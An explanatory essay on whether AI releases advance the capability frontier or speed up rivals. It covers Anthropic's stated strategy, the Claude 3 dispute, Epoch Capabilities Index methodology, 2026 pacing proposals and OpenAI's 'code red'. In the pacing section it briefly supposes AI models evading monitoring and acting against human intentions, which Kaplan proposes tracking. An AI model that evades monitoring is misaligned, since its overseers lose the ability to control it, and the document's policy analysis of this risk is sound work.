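# Hype, capability and competitors' responses to AI releases

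## Why people ask whether a release advances the frontier

In AI, the frontier is the highest level of general capability that any system has reached. People say that a company "advances the frontier" when it releases a system that raises this level, but also when its announcement sends competitors hurrying to catch up. These often happen together, but either can happen without the other, and much of the argument about how AI companies should behave depends on which one the speaker means.

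A *model* is the trained core of an AI system, a large set of numbers called parameters that a computer adjusts during training until the program predicts text, code or images well. Companies that train models at or near the frontier, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are *frontier developers*. A developer *releases* a model when it lets outsiders use it, usually through a chat application or an *application programming interface* (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model and receive answers while the model stays on the developer's computers. Some developers also publish the parameters so that anyone can run and adapt the model, which is called a release with *open weights*. A *demonstration* only shows outsiders a system they cannot yet freely use, perhaps through a video, a staged presentation or a few selected examples. Developers usually have models they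 have not released, so the *public frontier*, which counts only models that outsiders can use, tends to lie below the real one.

People rank models mostly by *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of the best known is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020 on which random guessing earns 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI lists the scores of OpenAI's models: 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. GPT-4 scored 42.5 points higher than GPT-3, and the two later models together added 3.8. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. Near that limit, a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another, which is one reason people disagree about whether a release advanced anything.

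### Why speed worried people

People who regard advanced AI as dangerous have a particular reason to care about competition. Testing a model and fixing its faults takes time, and a developer who expects a rival to release something better next month has a motive to cut that time short. The rival has the same motive. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay setting out the company's strategy, warns that competitive races could lead corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. If that is right, a company can do harm by releasing a safe model, because the release puts pressure on its competitors to hurry.

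The warning was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own business. Several of its founders had led the training of GPT-3 and were now building large models at a company whose stated purpose was safety. Anthropic argued that some safety research needs frontier models, because the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level and some safety techniques do not work on small models. It also wanted to see how safety methods change as models grow, and to have convincing evidence if large models turned out to be very dangerous. The company conceded that this created a difficult trade-off. It held that safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that a cautious developer that fell far behind would be unable to study the relevant models.

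Many people in the AI safety community took from this the rule of thumb that a safety-focused company should stay close enough to the frontier to study it, but let others push it forward. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that it omits how the company's actions would affect other labs and the incentives to accelerate that founders, funders and employees would all face. This objection is central because judging whether a release speeds up the field requires some account of how rivals react.

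### What Anthropic wrote

Readers later closely examined a passage in which Anthropic described its capabilities research, meaning work that makes models better at tasks in general. Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish such work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." The rate here is the speed of the whole field's progress. A company can increase it without building anything better than what already exists, for instance by publishing a training method that a slower competitor then adopts.

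The company added that it aims to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)." The concern is still how other developers will respond. Although a rival cannot copy a training method from a video, it can learn that something is possible and that a competitor already has it, which may be enough for the rival to redirect staff and money.

The passage applies a different measure to Claude, Anthropic's main model, comparing how good it is with the best model outsiders can already use. Anthropic had trained a first version in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of deploying it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had become smaller. This comparison probably served as a stand-in for the worry about speed, since rivals learn little from a new model if the public already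 has one about as good. But the wording allows a release to satisfy the comparison without resolving the worry. It also allows for some remaining gap, and Anthropic did not say that it would always wait for someone else to release an equal model first.

The words "generally" and "aim to" describe a habit and an intention, not a promise. The essay does announce future commitments, but these don't refer to competitors. Anthropic planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and to letting an independent organisation evaluate both capabilities and safety.

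Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had combined the same two ideas in an earlier interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. He said he thought the company should not build models far bigger than other organisations' models or "ramp up excitement or hype about giant models". Avoiding a lead in size limits capability, while avoiding hype limits what everyone else expects, even when the model is mediocre.

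### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, a family of three models, and announced that the largest, Opus, outperformed its peers on most of the common benchmarks. How far this was true depends on how the models are compared, as a later version of GPT-4 did better on several of the same tests. Users of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, were soon arguing about whether Anthropic had said it would not release a model that outperformed its peers.

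The evidence that Anthropic had a policy against advancing the frontier consists of recollections. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, recalled that Amodei had conveyed a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The phrase appears in the forum post *Anthropic AI made the right call* and the debate beneath it. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, then described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. Gwern remembered the policy as being that Anthropic would invest heavily and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best models and wait for someone else to move first. Gwern added that the first two versions of Claude, both weaker than GPT-4, had fitted that policy.

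The two accounts describe separate conversations, so together they carry some weight. But Gwern gave his almost a year and a half after the event, and only once Moskovitz's was already public. Neither man produced a written commitment.

Anthropic employees remembered things differently. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, had talked regularly with senior staff before joining and had never heard any of them say it. In the debate under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, Hubinger wrote that people at the company did speak of thinking carefully about when to release, but that these were "not commitments, just general thoughts about strategy", and attributed the confusion to honest miscommunication and a "game of telephone". A critic replied that another, unnamed Anthropic employee had confidently called the idea widespread in 2022. Hubinger had seen that employee's words and thought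 the critic was misdescribing them. Hubinger was also relying on memory, and was not present when Amodei spoke to Moskovitz or Gwern. The account is evidence of what people commonly said around the company, but it cannot settle what one investor heard.

Several participants argued instead that no company with billions of dollars of outside investment would plausibly hold back its best product for long. One concluded that Anthropic could never have promised to do so, while another had expected all along that Anthropic would break the promise. The premise is reasonable, but it doesn't show which of them was right.

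Another answer was that the rule had changed, or had finally become clear. In September 2023 Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the training and release of more capable models to safeguards against the harm they could do. Under the policy, Anthropic judges that harm without taking other developers' language models into account, so it cannot use a rival's dangerous release to justify its own. Whether it may release a model therefore depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, even if the model is far ahead of every competitor or behind them all. Some months after Claude 3's release, a forum user reported having asked Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. The company reportedly said it had none, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it was released.

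Critics accepted that the policy permits advancing the frontier. They complained that its text is equally consistent with staying behind the frontier, so readers who already believed in the older restraint could not tell that it was gone. That is a fair complaint about communication, but it does not show that a commitment existed.

Much of the dispute was over the meaning of "frontier" and "meaningfully". In a leaked pitch deck, Anthropic had told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Critics thought this contradicted a policy of restraint. Gwern disagreed, since a company can lead the frontier without advancing the public one if it keeps its best model private and sells its second best. Some users thought that a model comparable to one OpenAI had released a year earlier could not be a meaningful advance. Others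 found Opus better in daily use than its scores suggested, and called it a small but meaningful advance.

One critic in the debate under *Anthropic AI made the right call* cared less about the scores. The critic argued that if Anthropic publicly claims to have advanced the state of the art, anyone who wants to enforce a commitment has to act on that claim, because outsiders cannot hold a company to account while discounting its own statements. The reply was that companies routinely exaggerate their products, and that the harm from creating hype is a separate issue from honesty.

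The effect-based view is separate and doesn't depend on a developer having made a promise. On this view, what matters is what rivals come to believe about a model and what they do in response, whatever its actual abilities. After Claude 3's release, for example, forum users voted on a list of statements, one of which was that marketing the model as significant progress over GPT-4 had worsened the race whether or not it was significant progress.

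Most voters rejected the statement that deploying Claude 3 had increased AI risk, although one participant warned against treating that result as approval of the release. The post, *Anthropic AI made the right call*, argues that Claude 3 slowed OpenAI down. On its account, a company with a monopoly on the best model can charge high prices, so investors will invest heavily in it. If two or three comparable models are on the market, investors expect lower profits and split their money between the makers. A commenter asked whether that would mean competition leads to worse products, and the post offers no investment data that might answer the question. Both sides of this exchange were judging the release by its effect on other companies.

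### Two definitions

AI developers themselves still regularly use both meanings. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt common limits based on measures such as pretraining loss, which tracks how well a raw model predicts text, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Both treated the frontier as a level of capability. The same month METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Its concern here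 was knowledge that rivals lacked, rather than any model.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, connects the two meanings. Anthropic's strategy is to set an example of responsible practice that competitors then copy. Amodei writes that this works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as an admission that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long criticism of the company, grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Amodei is claiming that a higher level of capability causes faster progress. If that were true of every release, and nothing else sped rivals up, the two meanings would apply to the same releases and there would be no need to distinguish them.

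A release advances the frontier under the *capability-based definition* if the model can do more than the best earlier model, and under the *effect-based definition* if it makes other developers reach greater capabilities sooner than they otherwise would have. The grid below sorts releases by *capability step* and *competitor response*. The capability step is how much more capable the new model is than the best earlier public model. The competitor response is what rivals visibly do afterwards, such as bringing a launch forward or reassigning staff.

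| | Large competitor response | Small competitor response |
|---|---|---|
| **Large capability step** | An advance under both definitions, if the release caused the response | An advance under the capability-based definition only |
| **Small capability step** | Chiefly an advance under the effect-based definition, if the release caused the response | Little or no advance under either definition |

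The condition about cause is needed because a rival's visible response suggests that a release had an effect but doesn't prove it. A rival that launches a model two weeks after a competitor may have set the date months earlier, and one that rushes out a copy of a popular product may be no closer to a more capable model than before.

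## Measuring how far a release advances capability

Placing a release in the grid takes two measurements, and the capability step is the easier one. It is the new model's score on a scale of general capability minus the highest score of any model the public could already use. A positive step means the release raised the public frontier by that amount. A model that scores below an existing rival has a negative step, even if it greatly improves on its developer's earlier models.

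Advances in capability are hard to measure with a single benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second is much more capable. An easy benchmark also hides differences, because recent models all score near 100%. Ho and colleagues propose a statistical method that combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation where several of them work, uses it to produce the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks.

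### How the index works

Epoch assumes that three numbers determine how well a model does on a benchmark: the model's capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D*, and the benchmark's slope *α*. The expected score, from 0 to 1, is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. The expected score is 50% when the model's capability, *C*, equals the benchmark's difficulty, *D*. It approaches 100% as *C* rises above *D* and 0% as *C* falls below it. Epoch publishes *C* as the model's ECI.

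The slope sets how fast the score changes around the halfway point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on the shallower benchmark and 25% on the steeper one. At an ECI of 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on the shallower benchmark and 13 on the steeper one. The steeper benchmark is therefore better for separating two models close to its difficulty, but nearly useless for models far above or below it.

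Epoch estimates all three numbers together from the benchmark scores. This is possible because some models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose one model has taken only an old, easy test and another has taken only a new, hard one. Their scores can't be compared directly, but if a third model has taken both tests, its results show how much harder the new one is. Ho and colleagues applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, fewer than a fifth of the possible pairings.

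The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the formula predicts the same results. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore chooses the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Because these two values are set, they have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them. Only differences between models are meaningful, so 150 is not "15% better" than 130. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

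Epoch AI gives each of the other scores a 90% interval, a range of values reasonably consistent with the data. For the table it compiled in September 2026, it repeated the calculation on 500 bootstrap samples, which are random resamplings of the data, to see how much the scores change. Its methodology page describes a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each number directly.

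Epoch AI refits its whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, which changes old scores. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 138.81 at its high-effort setting in an earlier version of the index and 141.11 in the September table. Comparing those two scores would suggest a gain of more than two points in a model that hadn't changed. Both scores in a capability step must therefore come from the same version. The scores below come from the September table unless the text names another scale.

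### Claude 3 Opus against GPT-4

Claude 3 Opus, the model at the centre of the dispute over Anthropic's supposed promise, scores 126.51 (interval 122.1 to 128.9). The best earlier public model, the original GPT-4 of March 2023, scores 126.19 (interval 120.8 to 130.1). The capability step is 0.3 points, and Opus's whole interval lies inside GPT-4's.

Opus's gain of 0.3 points is tiny. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and ideal difficulty, it adds less than two percentage points to the expected score. Epoch found that the frontier rose by about 6 points a year before the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, Opus's gain equals roughly three weeks of progress, though Opus came out nearly a year after GPT-4.

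A lead of 0.3 is very weak evidence of a real difference when each estimate is uncertain by several points. Overlapping intervals don't strictly prove that the two models are equal, though, because the estimates share some of their error. A better test would calculate the difference between the models in each of the 500 samples and count how often it was positive.

Critics compared Opus with OpenAI's newer versions of GPT-4, but this changes little on the ECI. The November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo scores 125.98, slightly below the original GPT-4 and 0.5 below Opus. OpenAI's June 2023 update to GPT-4 scores only 121.92. Either that update made the model about four points worse, or the estimates for models of this period are off by several points. The second possibility is a good reason to distrust small differences between these models' scores. Another GPT-4 Turbo, released in April 2024, scores 127.61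 and overtook Opus within weeks of its release.

The earlier fit by Ho and colleagues is a partial check. On its scale, which differs from that of the September table, GPT-4 scores 1.60, Claude 3 Opus 1.67 and GPT-5, at high effort, 2.65. Opus therefore covered about a fifteenth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with about a seventy-fifth in the September table. The step is about five times as large in the earlier fit, but small in both. The general score therefore gives little support to Anthropic's reported belief that Claude 3 was noticeably beyond the state of the art.

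Some other releases that took the top score give a sense of proportion:

| Release | Date | ECI (90% interval) | Best earlier public model | Capability step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 126.5 (122.1–128.9) | GPT-4, 126.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.6 | +1.2 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 136.6 (133.0–138.0) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | +6.6 |
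| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | +0.8 |

Of the steps here, only o1-mini's is beyond reasonable doubt. The model it overtook is an anchor, whose score has no error, so the interval on the step runs from about 3 to 8 points. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. By that rule of thumb, o1-mini could handle tasks two and a half times as long as its best predecessor could, and Claude 3 Opus could handle tasks about 4% longer than its own best predecessor could.

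Frontier progress then sped up to about 14 points a year, but in many small steps. In the September table, the twelve record-setting releases after o1-mini raised the record by a median of 2.2 points. The Decoder, in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, counts 17 changes of lead since Opus displaced GPT-4, with each leader staying on top for a median of about seven weeks. Developers can now frequently announce the world's best model, but such an announcement is often a poor measure of the size of the advance.

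### Choices that change the verdict

The definition above counts only public models. In December 2026 Anthropic published results for three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. If Anthropic releases the November model while the public frontier is unchanged, the public will see a large capability step, although the company will have had the model for months. The internal date matters more to someone worried about AI speeding up AI research, because a developer can use a model for its own research without releasing it. Rivals can respond only to what they know about, so the public frontier is the better baseline for studying their reactions.

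According to an online reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code for its internal index and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few results connect the internal data with the public data, so scores from the two indexes are not directly comparable.

Developers usually prefer to compare a new model with their own previous one. Claude 3 Opus is 8.2 points above Claude 2.1, Anthropic's previous release, and Gemini 3 Pro is 7.2 above the last version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users who stay with one company experience these larger jumps. GPT-5 is the extreme case, scoring 23.8 points above GPT-4 but only 2.5 above the best model available the day before its release.

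The choice of baseline can also change conclusions about the whole field. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in a late-2026 entry in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that only OpenAI sped up in 2024. Anthropic's best scores followed their old trend until late 2025, then began rising about twice as fast. On this reading, the two companies each sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice, and "the frontier" was whichever company was faster at the time.

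A single general score also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability is not really one number and say they assumed so for simplicity. They checked how badly the assumption fails by comparing each model's actual results with those the formula predicts. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained about 81% of the variation on average, which is good enough for most purposes. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. A release could therefore be a large step in programming while barely moving the general score, and a rival that sells programming tools would have good reason to respond to it.

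Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. It warns that highly specialised models may get low general scores despite being very capable in their field, and that developers can inflate a model's scores by training it towards particular benchmarks. There is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

Epoch calculates the ECI from benchmark scores alone, so a developer can halve the price of an existing model, or put it behind a chat window that millions of people find easy to use, without changing the model's ECI. Releasing a model's weights doesn't change its score either. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B came out in July 2024 with a score of 129.0, a point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its capability step was negative. But Meta let other developers download the model and build on it, which was probably worth more than the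 missing point to a company with no strong model of its own.

### "Pacing the frontier" in 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. The proposals that followed specified capability as the thing to be paced.

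The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave the most explicit definition of pacing. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define it as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed" in one country or internationally. They suggest that a government could measure the level with the ECI, preferably adding private benchmarks so that companies can't train for them. They count internal models as part of the frontier. The simplest of their four options, a temporary pause, would stop companies from improving even models they had no plans to release.

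The common limits that Pachocki proposed are based on a measure closer to the training process. During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The *loss* is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next, and *perplexity* is the same quantity in another form. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that progress in prediction drives most advances in AI, and published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's code.

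Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster. Pachocki expected new transformative capabilities when this logarithm reached roughly 0.68 to 0.7, a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is natural.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected to measuring perplexity per token because Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's perplexity looks lower and its models appear closer to any fixed limit. This seems fixable, for example by dividing the total loss on a shared text by its length in characters.

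Kaplan, replying on behalf of Anthropic, raised the deeper difficulty that loss depends only on pretraining. It therefore misses the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward a model for doing well on tasks such as solving problems or writing code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of a Chinese news site, reports the figures that Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let through o3, the more capable model. Epoch's index puts the four models in the same order, so the ranking doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.

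Kaplan also objected that a company could easily stay under the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. Another objection was that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against human intentions. Kaplan proposed tracking, alongside loss, the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research.

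Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much progress a limit on loss would leave uncontrolled. Among models with equally good pretraining, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share this concern and think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher with more reinforcement learning. They still favour the limit because it would slow progress somewhat and others could improve the policy later.

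These proposals all measure capability, but their proponents also consider what rivals learn. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Larsen and colleagues, by contrast, worry that under a limit on perplexity, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and that a leak of those methods could speed up everyone else. Pachocki hesitated before publishing OpenAI's loss curve because "it gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

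In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei treats competition as a danger there, since commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and presents coordination as a way for companies to take more care without giving up their commercial advantage. In the November sequel, Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, and also describes a way to influence rivals that doesn't involve a model. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few have done so, Amodei writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

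## Measuring how far a release speeds up rivals

The effect-based definition compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so one of the two dates it needs is always missing. Take a level of capability *c*, such as a score of 155 on the ECI. The *counterfactual effect* of a release at that level is

effect(*c*) = date rivals would have reached *c* without the release − date they reach *c* with it

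An effect of 30 days means the release brought rivals to that level a month sooner. A negative effect means it delayed them, which could happen if a rival dropped long-term research to repair a product. The effect can vary between rivals and between levels, so the same release might speed up a rival's next model and delay the one after. A natural choice for a single number for the whole field is the date on which the first rival reaches the level. A release with a positive effect works against pacing, as Lifland and colleagues define it.

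The word "reach" is ambiguous because a developer can finish a model well before releasing it, and "reach" could refer to either date. For example, a rival might finish a model scoring 155 on 1 February and plan to launch it on 15 March. If a competitor releases something impressive on 31 January, the rival might launch on 1 February instead, six weeks early, and still finish its next model, scoring 160, on 1 September as planned. The competitor's release would then have brought the launch forward by six weeks without speeding up the rival's progress in capability, since the rival would have had a 155 model on 1 February and a 160 model on 1 September either way.

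An early launch can still do harm. If the rival had planned to spend those six weeks on safety testing, the public gets a less tested model. The launch might also bring in money for more computing power, which would have a real effect at a higher level later. But the earlier launch date doesn't mean that AI progress has jumped forward by six weeks.

Delaying a training run by several weeks may postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. In November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for Anthropic's position in the race, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project modelled the same delay's effect on when dangerous capabilities would arrive in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and estimated a median postponement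 of two to three days.

### Attention, investors, response and effect

News reports about a big release tend to mix up public attention, investors' reactions, rivals' visible responses, and how much sooner rivals reached greater capabilities than they would have without it. Only the last is the counterfactual effect. The four were easy to mix up after Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025.

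Much of the coverage concerned users. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, cites Gemini's growth to 650 million monthly users as a sign of Google's momentum, but that figure is for October, before the release. Attention also doesn't follow capability closely. In December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro raised the ECI record by 2.0 points, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 2.8, yet Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, found the reaction to GPT-5.2 "remarkably muted" and thought people were tired of new models.

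Gemini 3 sharply raised Google's share price, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. But a share price reflects expected profits, and Google could raise its profits by taking customers from OpenAI without speeding up anyone's research. Share-price studies can date investors' reactions precisely, but they have the same limitation. OpenAI's visible response was also large, and it is the best place to look for changes that would not have happened without the release.

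### Ranking the evidence

Outsiders can sometimes see five kinds of evidence that a rival responded to a release. The table ranks them by how well they show that the release was the cause.

| Rank | Evidence | Why it points to the release | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A changed launch date, with the old date on record | The old date is an estimate of what would have happened otherwise | The rival's own work finished early |
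| 2 | An internal memo that names the release | A manager gives the reason at the time, to people who must act on it | Managers also write memos to motivate staff |
| 3 | Reassigned teams and postponed projects | The rival gives something up | A reorganisation already under way, or another competitor's release |
| 4 | A copied product | Two companies rarely invent the same odd details separately | Both companies were following the same research or customer requests |
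| 5 | New spending | The rival expects to need more staff or computing power | Companies plan large investments long in advance, for many reasons |

The ranking concerns cause only. A memo may prove that managers were alarmed without proving that they did anything useful about it.

A launch that merely follows a competitor's launch is weaker evidence than anything in the table. Between 12 November and 17 December 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a total of six notable models. When launches are that close together, almost any new model will appear within a week or two of another company's.

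### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's "code red"

On 1 December, 13 days after Gemini 3 Pro came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red", the phrase Google had used about ChatGPT in 2022. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," Altman wrote, according to Goldman, who relied on a report by The Information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported from its own sources that Altman had called for a "surge" to improve the product.

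After the memo, OpenAI delayed work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse, according to the Associated Press (2025). Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* adds that Altman arranged daily calls and temporary transfers between teams. Fortune (2025) describes several of the postponed projects as major sources of future revenue, which OpenAI was relying on to break even by 2030. The alarm was probably sincere, since OpenAI could have looked busy without delaying projects it needed for revenue.

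Altman also promised that a new reasoning model, which beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests, would come out the following week. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. The evidence is mixed on whether Gemini 3 brought the launch date forward, although the sequence looks like a clear example of one release provoking another.

Some of the evidence suggests that OpenAI moved the launch forward. 9to5Mac's *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration*, which drew on reporting by The Verge, said to expect the upgrade sooner than planned because of the code red. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come 97 days after GPT-5. TechCrunch (2025), in *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, mentions reports that some employees had asked for a later release, which would make little sense if everyone had been working comfortably towards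 11 December.

OpenAI gave a different account. Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters the code red had helped with the release but was not why the model was coming out that week. Simo said the model had been "in the works for a while". OpenAI also said that a group of early customers had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn points out that, if so, OpenAI had finished the model before Altman declared the code red, only ten days before the launch. It is unclear whether OpenAI had also finished it before Gemini 3 appeared, 23 days before the launch, because "several weeks" could mean more or less time than that.

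The gap of only 29 days before GPT-5.2 is also weaker evidence of a response to Gemini 3 than it looks. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's next three record-setting releases came after gaps of 56, 28 and 49 days, so a 29-day gap was unusual in autumn 2025 but ordinary a few months later. Competition may have shortened those later gaps too, so they don't prove that GPT-5.2 was on schedule. But they make it unsafe to assume that the earlier gap of 97 days was OpenAI's normal pace and that Gemini 3 brought GPT-5.2 forward by the difference of more than two months.

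The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI had a nearly finished model and released it somewhat early, much as in the invented example. The model's history supports this. According to Kahn, GPT-5.2 was the model known inside OpenAI as "Garlic". *OpenAI Developing ‘Garlic’ Model to Counter Google’s Recent Gains* (Palazzolo, 2025) reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told colleagues in the week before the memo that Garlic was doing well in tests. Palazzolo treated Garlic as separate from the reasoning model due the following week and guessed that a version of Garlic would appear by early 2026, so there may have been two projects, or reporters may have confused them. eWeek's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks New ‘Garlic’ AI Model* traces the work back further. Garlic reportedly included fixes that OpenAI had made while pretraining another model, "Shallotpeat", which had been in development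 since at least October.

The most useful evidence about capability comes from Chen's interview in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), recorded a few days after Gemini 3's release. Chen said OpenAI already had internal models that performed at Gemini 3's level and would release them soon. A research chief has a reason to say this after a rival's success, but GPT-5.2's score supports the claim. The standard version scores 153.3 on the ECI, against Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1, and OpenAI is unlikely to have built it from scratch in three weeks. Gemini 3's release therefore had roughly no effect on when OpenAI developed that level of capability, and perhaps brought public access to it forward by a few weeks.

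### After GPT-5.2

The effect on OpenAI's later models is harder to judge, and it could have been negative. Altman wanted better personalisation, image generation, speed and reliability, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). These improvements make a chatbot more pleasant to use but mostly don't make the underlying model more capable. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Altman told teams to pause the Sora video app and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If researchers spent December on ChatGPT instead of the next generation of models, the release of Gemini 3 may have slowed OpenAI's progress towards more capable models.

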